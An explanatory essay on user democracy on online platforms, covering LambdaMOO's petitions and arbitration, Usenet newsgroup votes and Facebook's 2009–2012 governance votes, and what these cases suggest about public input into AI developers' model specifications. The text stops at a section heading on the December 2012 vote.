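# User democracy on online platforms and what it teaches about governing AI models

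## What does it mean for users to govern a platform, and why compare that with AI?

Users govern an online platform when they help make its rules, enforce them or judge disputes under them. *The Perils of Platform Misgovernance* (Gowder, 2023) uses "platform" to mean an internet enterprise that lets people interact and captures part of the value they create, usually through advertising or commissions. Foundations and hobbyists run similar services without making a profit. Each service has an owner, which is the company, foundation or person who controls the servers and can change the rules. States also govern platforms through privacy or competition law, but that is separate from how an owner governs its users.

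Most platform owners set the rules alone, but some have shared the work with users. Players of LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world that opened in 1990, could change its rules by petition, volunteers write most of Wikipedia's policies, and Facebook put its terms to user votes between 2009 and 2012. The companies that train AI models now face a similar choice about whether to involve users. Their staff decide how systems with hundreds of millions of users should answer questions about politics, medicine or public figures, and those users have little formal say.

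### How an owner makes rules

The most visible rules are the terms of service, the contract a user accepts on signing up. Ethan Zuckerman, who is not a lawyer, wrote the terms for Tripod, an early host of free personal homepages, in late 1995. He wanted to signal what Tripod would prohibit and to create some form of due process before its "abuse" team, a branch of customer service, began deleting pages (Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci, 2023, *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again*). Less visible content rules spell out what staff should remove, and they tend to grow case by case. Nicole Wong, a former senior lawyer at Google, recalled that the company at first had no real moderation policies except on copyright and child sexual abuse material.

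Software design also works as a rule, and a stricter one, because users cannot disobey it. In 2006 Facebook began selecting which posts would appear in each person's news feed. It tested the change extensively but did not consult users or hold a vote. The designers of Usenet, a network of discussion groups that dates from 1979, had left most filtering to readers, who could each keep a "killfile", a list of topics and authors to hide.

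Gowder points out that large platforms make rules in a way that is odd for a business. They have written rules and formal procedures, and they hire lawyers with government experience to draft them. A bank that refuses someone credit does not publish a code under which the customer can appeal, and a shopping mall has no body of law for ejecting rowdy shoppers. Gowder's explanation is that platforms face the kind of decision for which societies invented judges and written codes, because they must regulate an enormous and very diverse population, often across borders that national governments struggle to police. High stakes cannot explain the difference, since losing a Facebook post usually matters little, while a customer whose bank will not reverse a fraudulent charge may lose a lot of money.

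In other respects the owner is like a shopkeeper. Users do not elect the owner, investors expect a return, and dissatisfied customers can close their accounts. Yet Senator Ted Cruz asked Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, "who the hell elected you", a question people do not ask shopkeepers. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci describe a "customer service" model of governance, in which professionals decide with little input from the community. They say this model won out in the mid-1990s and offer several reasons. LambdaMOO had a few hundred regular participants, whereas the early web companies were gaining thousands of users a day. Investors wanted proof that a small team could keep order, and companies needed professionals who could respond quickly because of legal liability. The new users also no longer shared the background of students and technical staff at universities in rich countries.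 Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci do not claim that these reasons settle the matter, and the same reasons can be used to object to user governance today.

Their case for bringing users back in rests on legitimacy, meaning that people who lose a dispute still accept the result. They cite a survey by the legal scholars Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of people whom Facebook and Twitter had suspended, which found that those who thought the process fair were less likely to break the rules again. This finding is suggestive, but people inclined to obey may also be inclined to call a process fair, and a company can run a fair process without giving users any power. Gowder argues instead that companies need what users know. Company staff do not know what people in distant social circles can see, and those people have little reason to report it unless their reports change something. He limits the argument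 to harms that owners and the public both want to prevent, such as the spread of military propaganda on Facebook during the genocide in Myanmar, and leaves aside the conflicts over advertising and profit.

### Degrees of user power

User power comes in degrees. In order, from least to most:

1. Notice: the owner tells users about a change before making it. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company gave about two weeks' warning before removing its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT.
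2. Comment: users can object or suggest, and the owner then decides alone. OpenAI asked for opinions on the values and trade-offs in its October 2026 rules for model behaviour, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported.
3. Advisory vote: users vote, and the owner may set the result aside. Usenet readers could approve a new discussion group by a two-thirds majority with at least 100 more "yes" than "no" votes, but server administrators kept the power to create it.
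4. Binding vote: the owner has promised to carry out the result. LambdaMOO's players had approved 44 petitions by 1996, each of which permanently changed how the world worked.
5. Delegated authority over one area: users run part of the platform themselves. Volunteer moderators on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of separate forums, help write the rules of their own forums and enforce them.
6. Control that the owner cannot revoke: users hold the servers. Fan-fiction writers, tired of sudden shutdowns and policy changes elsewhere, built the non-profit Archive of Our Own under the slogan "own the servers".

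A single institution can belong to two of these levels. Meta, Facebook's parent company, must carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations within 60 days. The board's members are former politicians, activists and journalists, so Meta has given up this power without handing it to users.

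The order of the levels also doesn't reflect how important a decision is. A binding vote on a trivial matter gives users less power than an advisory vote that the owner would be embarrassed to ignore, and on Usenet strong democratic norms gave votes real weight. Still, at every level except the last, users' power depends on the owner's restraint. When a law firm posted an advertisement to 5,500 Usenet groups, some administrators who had long respected the network's free-speech norms began blocking prolific spammers on their own authority, over the protests of others. An owner is more likely to keep a promise when breaking it would hurt the owner, which economists call a credible commitment. "Lock-in" here means an arrangement that would harm the owner for taking back power it gave users early on, though the word usually describes customers who cannot easily leave a supplier.

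### Voice, exit and fork

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Members can use voice, which means complaining or voting from within, or exit, which means leaving. Voice is often effective because members could leave. In the 1980s, hobbyists used home computers to run bulletin boards, small online services that callers reached by telephone. These boards were not democracies, because the operator had absolute technical power and callers voted on nothing. Yet operators listened, as Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci describe, because a neglected caller could dial another board in the same area code, and some boards depended on callers' dues. TARDIS, a board that four friends ran in Terre Haute, Indiana, kept its software simple enough for blind users' screen readers and won a very loyal following.

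A service with a strong network effect becomes more valuable to each user as more people join, so a person who quits a large social network loses contacts that no rival can supply. Threatening to leave therefore puts much less pressure on the platform unless many people leave together.

A fork reduces that loss. People who leave a project copy its open content or code and continue it under other management. How much they can take depends on what the owner has published. OpenAI has placed its rules for model behaviour in the public domain, so anyone may reuse the text, but rebuilding ChatGPT would require the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which others can run and customise on their own machines whatever the company later decides.

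### How a developer sets a model's behaviour

ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce replies. The developer, the company that trains the model, first writes a model specification, which describes how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines firm rules with defaults that others can change. The developer then trains the model to follow the specification more closely and tests the result, though the model's behaviour still departs from the specification in places.

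The model also receives instructions at the time of use, both from users and from operators, which are businesses that build their own products on the model (OpenAI's documents call them "developers"). Instructions can conflict, so OpenAI assigns each one a level of authority. Since September 2025 the levels have been, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Operators and users cannot override rules at the top two levels. Guidelines, which cover matters such as tone, are the easiest to override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard safety rule applies that no instruction can override. If a user asks the model to "roast" them, or insult them for fun, it should generally do so, because the request outranks a lower-level default against abuse.

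A user therefore has wide power within their own conversations but very little over the rules that apply to all conversations. This is closer to the Usenet killfile, which let a reader hide posts from their own view, than to the Usenet vote, which helped decide whether a new newsgroup was created for everyone.

Company staff write those general rules. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves each update. Public comment is one input among several. OpenAI has also run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It made some changes in response, but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Under the October 2026 revision, OpenAI still writes the document and sets the boundaries within which operators and users give directions (Newsroom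 America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe it as the "final authority" on the company's vision for the model. It credits named individuals, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as authors, and thanks outside reviewers in the acknowledgements. Anthropic recognises three "principals" whose instructions count: itself, operators and users.

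On the scale of user power, OpenAI's public can comment on the rules, mostly after they are in force. People disagree about whether publishing such documents helps or hinders public control. An article on the *California Law Review*'s site, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, argues that the constitution's answer to who decides is plainly "Anthropic", and that the document's thoroughness makes open political questions look settled. OpenAI says that a public text gives critics something stable to argue with, and that the company cannot change a written rule without making the change explicit. These views can both be right, because publishing a rule makes it easier to criticize but doesn't give critics a vote on it.

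The specification is only one of the decisions involved. Developers also decide whether to build an AI system at all, which training data to use, how people label it, and which objectives training rewards. A small number of people usually make these choices too. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that affected groups have preferences worth counting at each of these stages.

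### Who makes the comparison

People inside AI companies have themselves drawn the parallel with online platforms. On 22 May 2023 Greg Brockman, then president of OpenAI, told a conference in San Francisco that the company was starting to think about democratic decision-making, and he offered Wikipedia as a model (Taipei Times, 2023). Wikipedia appealed to him because people with very different views must produce one text. They "have to come together to write a single article that meets some standards", he said, according to the event's host, Goldman Sachs (*OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’*, 2023). An AI developer has a similar task when choosing a default answer on a disputed subject.

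Three days later, OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 each in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), for experiments in deciding what rules AI systems should follow. It named Wikipedia among its inspirations, along with Community Notes, the Twitter feature through which users add context to misleading posts. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants. The suggested questions included when an assistant may give medical advice and how far it should adapt to a user's tastes. Nearly 1,000 applicants sought the grants, according to OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*.

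Brockman took Wikipedia as the inspiration for OpenAI's experiments, but the two are more alike in method than in how they distribute power. In the terms used above, Wikipedia's editors have delegated authority, because they write the article that readers see. The grant teams' participants were only commenting when they wrote recommendations to OpenAI, which stated that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

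### Five questions for every case

The same five questions help to tell such arrangements apart. One is what users could decide, since choosing the wording of a privacy policy gives them less power than choosing the design of the software. Another is whether the result bound the owner. OpenAI's list of ways democratic processes fail includes "participation washing", a consultation staged for appearance. One guard against it is for the owner to promise before the vote to honor the result.

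It matters who took part, because a few enthusiasts may speak for millions who never noticed the vote, and an organised group can capture a process that most people ignore. It also matters whether the decisions were sound. This is the hardest to judge, because people who disagree about a rule will usually disagree about whether adopting it was wise. It helps to know how well informed the participants were and whether the rule did what its supporters expected. Finally, it matters whether the arrangement lasted, and the main test of that comes when the owner first dislikes a result.

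## What happened when LambdaMOO handed its rules to its players?

In 1993 the administrators of LambdaMOO promised to carry out whatever changes its players voted for, within a few technical and legal limits. In May 1996 they took back the right to overrule those votes, and the players then approved the reversal by a large majority.

### The world and its wizards

Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, started LambdaMOO in October 1990. It belonged to a family of programs that his *Mudding* (1992) defines as text-only virtual realities that many people share over a network and can extend themselves. A visitor arrived in the coat closet of a house and moved from room to room by typing. The screen displayed a description of each room and a list of the people in it. Players talked, built their own rooms and wrote "verbs", small programs that let characters do new things.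 According to *1990 LambdaMOO*, a history of the game, only wizards could build in some similar games.

LambdaMOO's wizards were Curtis and a few others who had been there almost from the start. Jennifer Mnookin's *Virtual(ly) Law* (1996, reprinted in Ludlow's *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias*) calls them benevolent dictators. They set the rules of conduct, settled quarrels and decided how much disk space, or "quota", each player could fill. They could destroy a character for very bad behaviour, look up players' e-mail addresses, rewrite players' code and shut down LambdaMOO.

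By late 1992 more than 800 people a week were connecting from almost 30 countries, and the wizards felt they were losing control. In a memo titled "LambdaMOO Takes a New Direction", Curtis announced that the wizards were leaving "the discipline/manners/arbitration business" to the players and would from then on act as systems programmers, keeping the software running and secure. Mnookin places the memo in early 1993, but the wizards later dated it to 9 December 1992. Curtis acknowledged that he could still switch off the machine. He wrote that only "an utter fool" would end such an experiment, but this reassurance put no limit on his power.

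The memo gave players a responsibility but no procedure for exercising it. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci recount that the players largely ignored it for a few months.

### The Bungle case

In March 1993 a player using the name Mr. Bungle ran a program called a "voodoo doll", which made other characters appear to do things their players had not chosen. He used it in a public room to force female-presenting characters into violent sexual scenes. The journalist Julian Dibbell made the case famous that December with *A Rape in Cyberspace*. Dibbell wrote that most of the people involved were university students, in places as far apart as New York and Sydney. There was no physical contact, and no court of the time would have called it rape.

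The players argued about it on a mailing list and at an online meeting, which Bungle briefly attended. Many wanted him gone, but the players had no procedure for expelling anyone, and only a wizard had the technical power to do so. One wizard finally deleted the character, reluctantly and without a formal mandate, even though the wizards had renounced such decisions a few months earlier. But doing nothing would also have been a decision, because only the wizards could remove him.

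Curtis responded by creating a system of petitions and ballots. Charles Stivale, a player and researcher who wrote another chapter in Ludlow's collection, dates it to the summer and autumn of 1993. Curtis hoped it would be the last such change the wizards imposed. A few players objected that he had introduced democracy by decree, and voters later passed a ballot declaring the system legitimate.

### How a petition became code

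Mnookin sets out the procedure as it stood in early 1996:

1. A player whose character was at least 30 days old wrote a petition. The software opened a mailing list on which anyone could debate it.
2. Once ten players had signed, the author could submit the text to the wizards. Players could sign only after scrolling through the whole text.
3. A wizard checked, or "vetted", the petition against five conditions. It had to concern a suitable subject, be precise enough to carry out, be technically feasible, not endanger the system and not conflict with real-world law. Wizards could not refuse a petition because they disliked it. A wizard who refused one explained why on the mailing list, and the author could revise it and try again.
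4. The vetted petition then needed signatures equal to 5 per cent of the average number of votes on all ballots. If ballots drew 1,000 votes on average, that meant 50 signatures. A petition that missed the deadline expired.
5. Voting lasted two weeks. Players could change their votes but could not see which side was ahead. To pass, a ballot needed two "yes" votes for every "no", and abstentions did not count.
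6. A wizard changed the software. The wizards had already written notes on how they would do this, so that people knew roughly what they were voting for.

Players could use a petition to propose an escape-proof jail, a new way of creating characters or a change to the petition rules. By February 1996 they had approved 44 ballots. Some limited population growth, let experienced players eject a misbehaving guest for an hour, or let room owners ban other people from their rooms. A few were mainly declarations, for example that players would burn a homophobic petition in effigy.

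Only about 20 per cent of the eligible players who logged on during a typical voting period voted. As often happens in volunteer-run communities, a small active group made the laws for LambdaMOO's roughly 6,000 registered characters.

### Trials by volunteers

The players' first ballot created a system of arbitration. Anyone who had been a member for four months could volunteer as an arbitrator. A player could bring a case against one other player by claiming an actual injury, which could mean many things. The two sides agreed on an arbitrator or received one at random. Anyone could comment on the case's mailing list while the arbitrator gathered evidence. The losing side could not appeal, but the other arbitrators voted on the decision and overturned it if at least five voted against it and they outnumbered those in favour.

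Penalties ranged from a smaller quota to "toading", or permanent expulsion. However, an arbitrator could act only against the two parties and only inside LambdaMOO. Decisions set no precedent, and arbitrators could not change a bad general rule even when they saw that it had caused the dispute.

A dispute about helicopter pads raised the question of when a private creation becomes public property. A player named Yib kept the list of places where players could land aircraft. She left out Margeaux's pad, which was attached to the second floor of a house, because it did not seem outdoors enough. Margeaux replied that the list had become a public transport system and no longer belonged to Yib alone. As a compromise, Yib published her criteria and changed the code so that people could land on their own pads whether or not she had listed them. The arbitration could not settle the broader question,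 and players went on arguing about it.

Cases about speech and harassment were more common and more bitter. A player called lucifuge2 repeatedly used verbs that moved others against their will to places such as "Hell". Some players thought his victims should block him with the commands "@gag" and "@refuse". Others thought this wrongly put the burden on the victims, and a few blamed whoever had written the verbs. The arbitrator first proposed revealing where lucifuge2 connected from. After a public discussion, the penalty became two months of using a restricted type of character, which another participant had modelled on a day-care "time out". In another case against the same person, discussion turned a temporary ban into expulsion.

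The procedure could also fail the accused. In 1994 a player called SamIAm was suspended for six months after a case against him. According to Stivale, the arbitrator never published the charges, an anonymous accuser complained to the real-life administrator of SamIAm's computer system, and SamIAm could not mount a defence. Stivale's account should be read with caution, because he was a friend of the accused and had not seen the evidence, and a LambdaMOO wizard denied that the proceedings were secret. The case also affected MediaMOO, a similar world for media researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some members of its elected advisory council were parties to the case against SamIAm, and the council excluded him there too. Amy Bruckman, who ran MediaMOO, accepted the decision and then reversed it after a public discussion. Late that summer the council dissolved itself, partly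 because deliberation took too much time, and Bruckman went back to governing alone.

### Why the players could not repair their own system

By 1995 nearly everyone complained about arbitration, but they disagreed about what to do. One group, whom Mnookin calls formalizers, wanted stronger institutions. That spring they proposed an elected court to interpret the laws and hear challenges to how the wizards vetted and implemented petitions. More players voted for it than against it, but it fell short of the two-thirds it needed. Their opponents, the resisters, thought LambdaMOO was a game and already had too much law. They proposed that willing players settle quarrels by hitting each other with virtual plastic bats. Anyone hit often enough would be banned for 24 hours. None of the resisters' measures won even a simple majority.

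Mnookin gives full or partial tallies for four ballots that failed:

| Proposal | Yes | No | Abstentions | "Yes" share, without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make expulsion the recommended penalty for virtual rape | 541 | 379 | 167 | 59% |
| Let willing players settle quarrels with plastic bats | 345 | 376 | 268 | 48% |
| Protect free speech from disputes based only on content | 269 | 337 | not given | 44% |
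| Make authors of vetted political petitions wear a "boring" suit for three weeks | 304 | 404 | 253 | 43% |

The virtual rape proposal came directly out of the Bungle case. Its author tried to separate speech from action by treating quoted words as speech and descriptions of what a character did as action. Stivale opposed it because he thought it did not distinguish abuse from play clearly enough. A majority disagreed with him, but the proposal still failed.

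The two-thirds rule stopped a narrow majority from changing LambdaMOO for everyone. It also protected arbitration, which few people liked, because a little over a third of voters could block any replacement. Mnookin concludes more broadly that constant conflict over basic institutions may be more than a society can bear, but the voting rule alone could have produced much of the deadlock. Under a simple majority, LambdaMOO would have adopted the proposed court and the penalty for virtual rape, although the losing side might then have fought those measures instead.

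### The wizards return

On 16 May 1996 the wizards published "LambdaMOO Takes Another Direction", announcing that they were "reintroducing wizardly fiat". Petitions would continue, but the wizards could now veto or reinterpret any clause of a ballot that had passed, refuse to vet a petition for reasons outside the five conditions, and veto arbitrators' decisions.

The wizards' main argument was that the line between technical and social matters "is not a clear one and never can be". They had promised to make only technical decisions, but had inevitably made social ones and were harassed each time. They refused to let players elect wizards because LambdaMOO ran on one machine at one site, and someone had to be legally responsible for its use.

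A dispute over object numbers gave good evidence that the line between technical and social decisions was unclear. One player, hoping to own object number 93939, created and destroyed hundreds of objects to reach it, wasting numbers that everyone shared. A wizard brought an arbitration case, and the player temporarily lost some programming powers. Much of the debate was about whether the wizard could have stopped him without a case. Deciding who may use up the numbers is a social question, even though running out of them sounds like a technical problem.

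Vetting raised the same difficulty. Wizards turned down a petition to let players settle disputes by playing Scrabble, because two friends could invent a dispute and agree that the winner would receive more quota. The objection was sensible, but it concerned fairness as much as software. The most ambitious bill of rights waited more than a year for approval because the wizards found parts of it too unclear to implement. Whoever turns a public decision into code has to fill its gaps, and so do engineers who train an AI model to follow one.

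If technical work always involves social choices, players have more reason to want someone to check it, and the court proposal that failed in 1995 would have provided that check. This doesn't mean the wizards had to have the final say. They had stronger, practical reasons for having it, because they had to endure the abuse and their organisation carried the legal risk.

### How the players replied

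Some players mourned the announcement, and one called the day "black Thursday". Others thought it merely described how things had always been. One wrote that it "only removes the suspension-of-disbelief clause" under which everyone had been talking. Another argued that power goes to whoever controls the machine, and that players had no right to take it from Curtis because he had built the place. A few were more hopeful, saying that the wizards could delete any character but not a community that was willing to organise itself.

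The next day a player proposed a ballot asking the population to consent to the new arrangement. Critics found this absurd, since the wizards would rule whatever the result, and one compared it to consenting to the sunrise. It passed by 321 votes to 111, with 272 abstentions. Mnookin suggests that it passed because some people thought resistance was pointless, some preferred to let wizards act quickly, and many were tired of the quarrelling. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether players would have given up their power if they had been free to keep it.

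The wizards had offered players one binding vote, on whether to close LambdaMOO. If a petition to close it received at least as many "yes" votes as "no" votes, they would shut it down after eight weeks. The petition went to a ballot in March 1997 and drew the highest turnout in LambdaMOO's history. Players rejected it by 1,406 to 95, with 68 abstentions. They clearly wanted LambdaMOO to survive, but the ballot had no option for keeping it open while restraining the wizards.

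The following year there were fewer disputes, and players noticed that they could now ask a sympathetic wizard to step in. The wizards had invited new institutions, but nobody built any. In January 1999 a wizard expelled a long-standing critic without a hearing. Stivale compares this expulsion to the decision about Bungle six years earlier. LambdaMOO was still running in late 2022.

Later advocates of user governance sometimes omit that the wizards took back much of their power. In Nieman Lab's *Let the community work it out* (2023), Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci cite LambdaMOO as a place where power passed from wizards to players, but do not mention the reversal.

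### A simpler vote on Usenet

Usenet's users voted for years on a much narrower question, whether to create a new newsgroup. Someone who wanted a group posted a request for discussion, with reasons and a charter describing its subject. At least three weeks of debate followed, and then a call for votes. Like LambdaMOO, Usenet required a two-thirds majority, but it also required yes votes to outnumber no votes by at least 100, so a handful of enthusiasts couldn't create a group by themselves.

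Usenet administrators had far less to interpret than LambdaMOO's did. Creating a newsgroup was a routine operation, and people who voted against one could ignore it. A LambdaMOO ballot could change the world that all players shared, and each new law needed its own code.

The simpler vote avoided many arguments by leaving out the hardest questions. It gave users no way to decide what to do about Serdar Argic, an account that used automated software to post about 100 messages a day denying the Armenian genocide, sometimes in reply to posts about Thanksgiving turkey. Administrators could have cancelled the messages for everyone, but strong norms against censorship stopped them. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci describe how one administrator instead set up a newsgroup that cancelled Argic's posts only for those who subscribed to it. Like LambdaMOO's "@gag" command, this let people protect themselves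 without a collective decision.

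## What did Facebook let its users vote on, and how did the votes end?

Facebook gave its users a vote in 2009 because users were angry about its terms of service, whereas LambdaMOO's wizards had given players one because the wizards were tired of settling quarrels. Facebook held three votes between April 2009 and December 2012. It followed the result of the first and overrode the other two. In the third, users opposed a proposal to abolish voting, and Facebook abolished it anyway.

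### The protest of February 2009

On 4 February 2009 Facebook changed the clause in its terms of service that licensed the company to copy and display what users post. CRN's *Facebook Caves To User Pressure And Promises Bill Of Rights* reported that the new licence was "irrevocable" and "perpetual". According to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009), the consumer-affairs blog The Consumerist claimed that Facebook now had complete control over users' photos and other material, even after they closed their accounts.

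Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, at first defended the change. In a post that The Next Web reprinted in *Mark Zuckerberg's Official Response to Facebook's Change in Terms of Use* (2009), he compared a Facebook message to an e-mail, because the recipient keeps a copy even if the sender leaves. The comparison supported some permission lasting after a user left, but it didn't explain why the licence had to be so broad. About 150,000 people joined a protest group, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, threatened to complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law.

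Two weeks after the change, Facebook went back to its terms of September 2008. Scientific American's *Facebook does an about face--sort of--on its new terms of use* noted that these were not much different, since they also let the company keep archived copies of deleted material. Zuckerberg promised new terms. He compared Facebook to a country, which with more than 175 million users would have been the sixth most populous in the world, and called its terms a "governing document". openDemocracy's *E pluribus Facebook* accepted his claim that the company hadn't been trying to do anything surprising with people's information.

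### What the new rules allowed

On 26 February Facebook (2009) published two drafts, a list of ten principles and a Statement of Rights and Responsibilities. The Statement would replace almost 40 pages of terms with fewer than six. Under it, users owned what they posted, and Facebook's permission to use it ended when they deleted it. Two leaders of the protest, Julius Harper and Anne Kathrine Petterøe, had helped run the online group that collected users' concerns for the draft.

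The company also promised a procedure for later changes. It had four steps:

1. Facebook published a proposed change to its governing documents.
2. Users had a fixed period in which to comment. It was 30 days for the first drafts, and Facebook said later periods would vary with the type of change.
3. Facebook considered the comments and published a final proposal. If more than 7,000 users had commented on a change, it had to hold a vote.
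4. The result bound Facebook if more than 30 per cent of active users voted. Below that turnout quorum, the result was only advisory.

The first two steps resemble notice and comment, the procedure in which American federal agencies publish a draft regulation, take comments and then decide themselves. Unlike that procedure, Facebook's plan could lead to a binding vote.

From the start, however, Facebook excluded its products from user comments and votes, saying it would "continue to make independent decisions about the timing and rollout of products". Users couldn't vote on a new feature like the news feed of 2006, or on how Facebook ranked posts. They could in theory have limited products indirectly by voting on the text of the Statement, which products had to comply with.

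This left out much of what people were complaining about. According to MediaPost's *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS*, the seventh-largest group on Facebook in April 2009 was "Millions Against Facebook's New Layout & Terms of Service", with 2.7 million members. They could vote on the terms but not on the layout.

Five computer scientists at Cambridge found more gaps in the plan during the comment period. In *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*, Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues (2009) called it "democracy theatre", by analogy with security measures that reassure people without protecting them. Facebook chose the options on the ballot and could make changes for undefined "administrative reasons" without consulting anyone. It could also keep proposing the same change until users grew tired of voting. The quorum was 30 per cent of "active" users, whom Facebook would count itself,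 and the researchers thought that this turnout was probably unrealistic.

One of their objections was that users could vote only on the Statement, while Facebook could change its separate privacy policy without a vote. By 2012 the company had addressed this by giving the privacy policy, renamed the Data Use Policy, its own voting clause with the same two thresholds, which Silicon Republic quoted. The exemption for administrative changes remained.

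Facebook also announced a user council that would be more closely involved in discussing policies. It planned to invite the people who wrote the most useful comments on the drafts. CBS News' *Facebook Opens Up To User Debate And Vote* remarked that a truly open council would let users choose some members. It is unclear whether the council ever met. Facebook's posts about the process in 2012 discuss comments and votes but do not mention a council.

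### Three votes and their turnout

Press reports give conflicting turnout figures. Dividing the number of votes by Facebook's own rounded number of users gives the following results:

| Vote | Votes cast | Active users | Turnout | Votes needed for a binding result | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 665,654 | about 200 million | 0.33% | 60 million | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
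| June 2012 | 342,632 | over 900 million | 0.04% | 270 million | 87% for keeping the old documents | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | over 1 billion | 0.07% | 300 million | 88% for keeping the old documents | Adopted the new ones and ended voting |

Robertson's *Mark Zuckerberg wants to democratize Facebook* reports Facebook's exact count for 2009, and the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces the company's announcement of the exact count for June 2012. Facebook gave its user numbers for 2012 as minimums, so turnout was slightly lower than these percentages. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook*, used 1.06 billion users for December, which lowers turnout to 0.06 per cent.

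Some published figures are much less useful. VentureBeat's *No more voting* correctly reported that fewer than 10 per cent of users voted in June 2012, but 10 per cent is more than 250 times the actual turnout. TechCrunch's *Facebook forced by privacy activist to put policy changes up for worldwide vote* put the June quorum at 230 million people, which implies about 770 million active users. Turnout would still have been only 0.04 per cent with that many users.

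EPIC called the December vote the largest in Facebook's history. It drew only 3,218 more votes than the first, although Facebook had about five times as many users by then.

That growth made it easier for a small campaign to force a vote but harder to make the result binding. The trigger stayed at 7,000 comments, which was about one user in 29,000 in April 2009 and one in 143,000 by the end of 2012. The quorum was a percentage of users, so the number of votes needed for a binding result rose from 60 million to 300 million.

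### April 2009: users approve what Facebook proposed

From 16 to 23 April, users voted on the first documents, choosing between the existing terms and the new ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) complained that the two overlapped so much that finding the differences took an hour.

Users could comment before this vote. Facebook's February release set a 30-day comment period ending on 29 March, and Bonneau and colleagues counted 872 comments by 26 March. Engelmann and colleagues write that there was "no comment phase at all" and that Facebook published the proposal on 26 April 2009. The vote was already over by then, so the date is probably a mistake for 26 February. The first vote did not depend on the 7,000-comment trigger, because Facebook had promised to hold it however many people commented. By Bonneau and colleagues' count,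 the drafts would have fallen far short of that number.

The result was only advisory, but Facebook followed it. A spokesman told MediaPost that the company planned "to follow what our users are advising". This was easy to do because users had approved Facebook's own proposal. The vote gave the company public support for its new terms, but it did not show what Facebook would do if users rejected a proposal.

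*Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (Ortutay, 2009) reported that Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, called the turnout "a small number" and said the company would consider lowering the 30 per cent threshold for later votes. Facebook kept the same threshold for both votes in 2012, even though it had far more users by then and had already seen how few took part.

After the first vote, Facebook put eleven more proposals through the procedure. Only two drew enough comments for a vote, and the company decided the other nine alone. Engelmann and colleagues object that Facebook cut the comment period to seven or fourteen days for some proposals, although its original release had allowed for different lengths. They also say that comments seemed to have little or no influence on its decisions. Facebook said it had handled more than 150,000 comments by June 2012 and made dozens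 of substantive changes in response. It gave no examples in that announcement, and Engelmann and colleagues analysed only comments from around the final vote, so neither account is strong evidence of how much comments influenced Facebook's decisions over the whole period.

### June 2012: a campaign forces a vote

The second vote came from a campaign by Max Schrems, a 24-year-old Austrian law student. He had complained to the data protection authority in Ireland, where Facebook had its European headquarters, that the company was breaking European Union law. The authority audited Facebook, which then revised its documents. Schrems thought the revisions did not go far enough, so he used Facebook's own rules to challenge the changes.

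Facebook published changes to its privacy policy on 11 May. Schrems's group, Europe-v-Facebook, gave supporters a comment to paste that opposed the changes and asked for a vote on the group's own demands. Within a week the group had gathered more than 7,000 comments, according to *Europe-vs-Facebook group gathers comments in privacy battle* (2012). EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) gives the final totals as 10,500 comments in English and 30,000 on the German version of the page.

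The campaign got Facebook to hold a vote, but Facebook decided what was on the ballot. Schrems wanted the company to ask permission before collecting data or using it for advertising. Users could choose only between the old documents and Facebook's revised ones, which among other things let the company keep some advertising data for longer than 180 days. Schrems complained to The Register, in *Activist claims victory in forcing Facebook vote over rule changes* (2012), that the ballot gave users no real say on what the roughly 40,000 comments had asked for. He advised people to vote for the old policy so that Facebook would have to try again to satisfy the Irish regulators.

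Erin Egan, Facebook's chief privacy officer for policy, accused the campaign of misunderstanding what the process was for. Schrems was "interested in us changing our product, but these revisions are about our policy", she told TechCrunch. She said a "viral meme" had pushed the comments over the threshold and that "unfortunately the result is a vote". The rules did distinguish policy from products, but the two are hard to separate for a user worried about privacy, because a policy describes what the product does with personal data. Schrems replied that Facebook had demanded huge numbers of comments and then criticised the mass organising that produced them, according to Computerwoche's *User vote on Facebook privacy policies hasn't stemmed criticism*.

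Of the 342,632 people who voted between 1 and 8 June, about 297,883 wanted to keep the old documents. Facebook adopted the new ones anyway. This broke no promise, since turnout was far below the quorum. But Facebook had accepted an advisory result in 2009, and this time it rejected one in which a larger majority had voted against the new documents. Schrems had expected the company to change the procedure too, and told The Register this would have "that bitter taste" of democracy being respected only when it produces the right results.

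### December 2012: the vote to end voting

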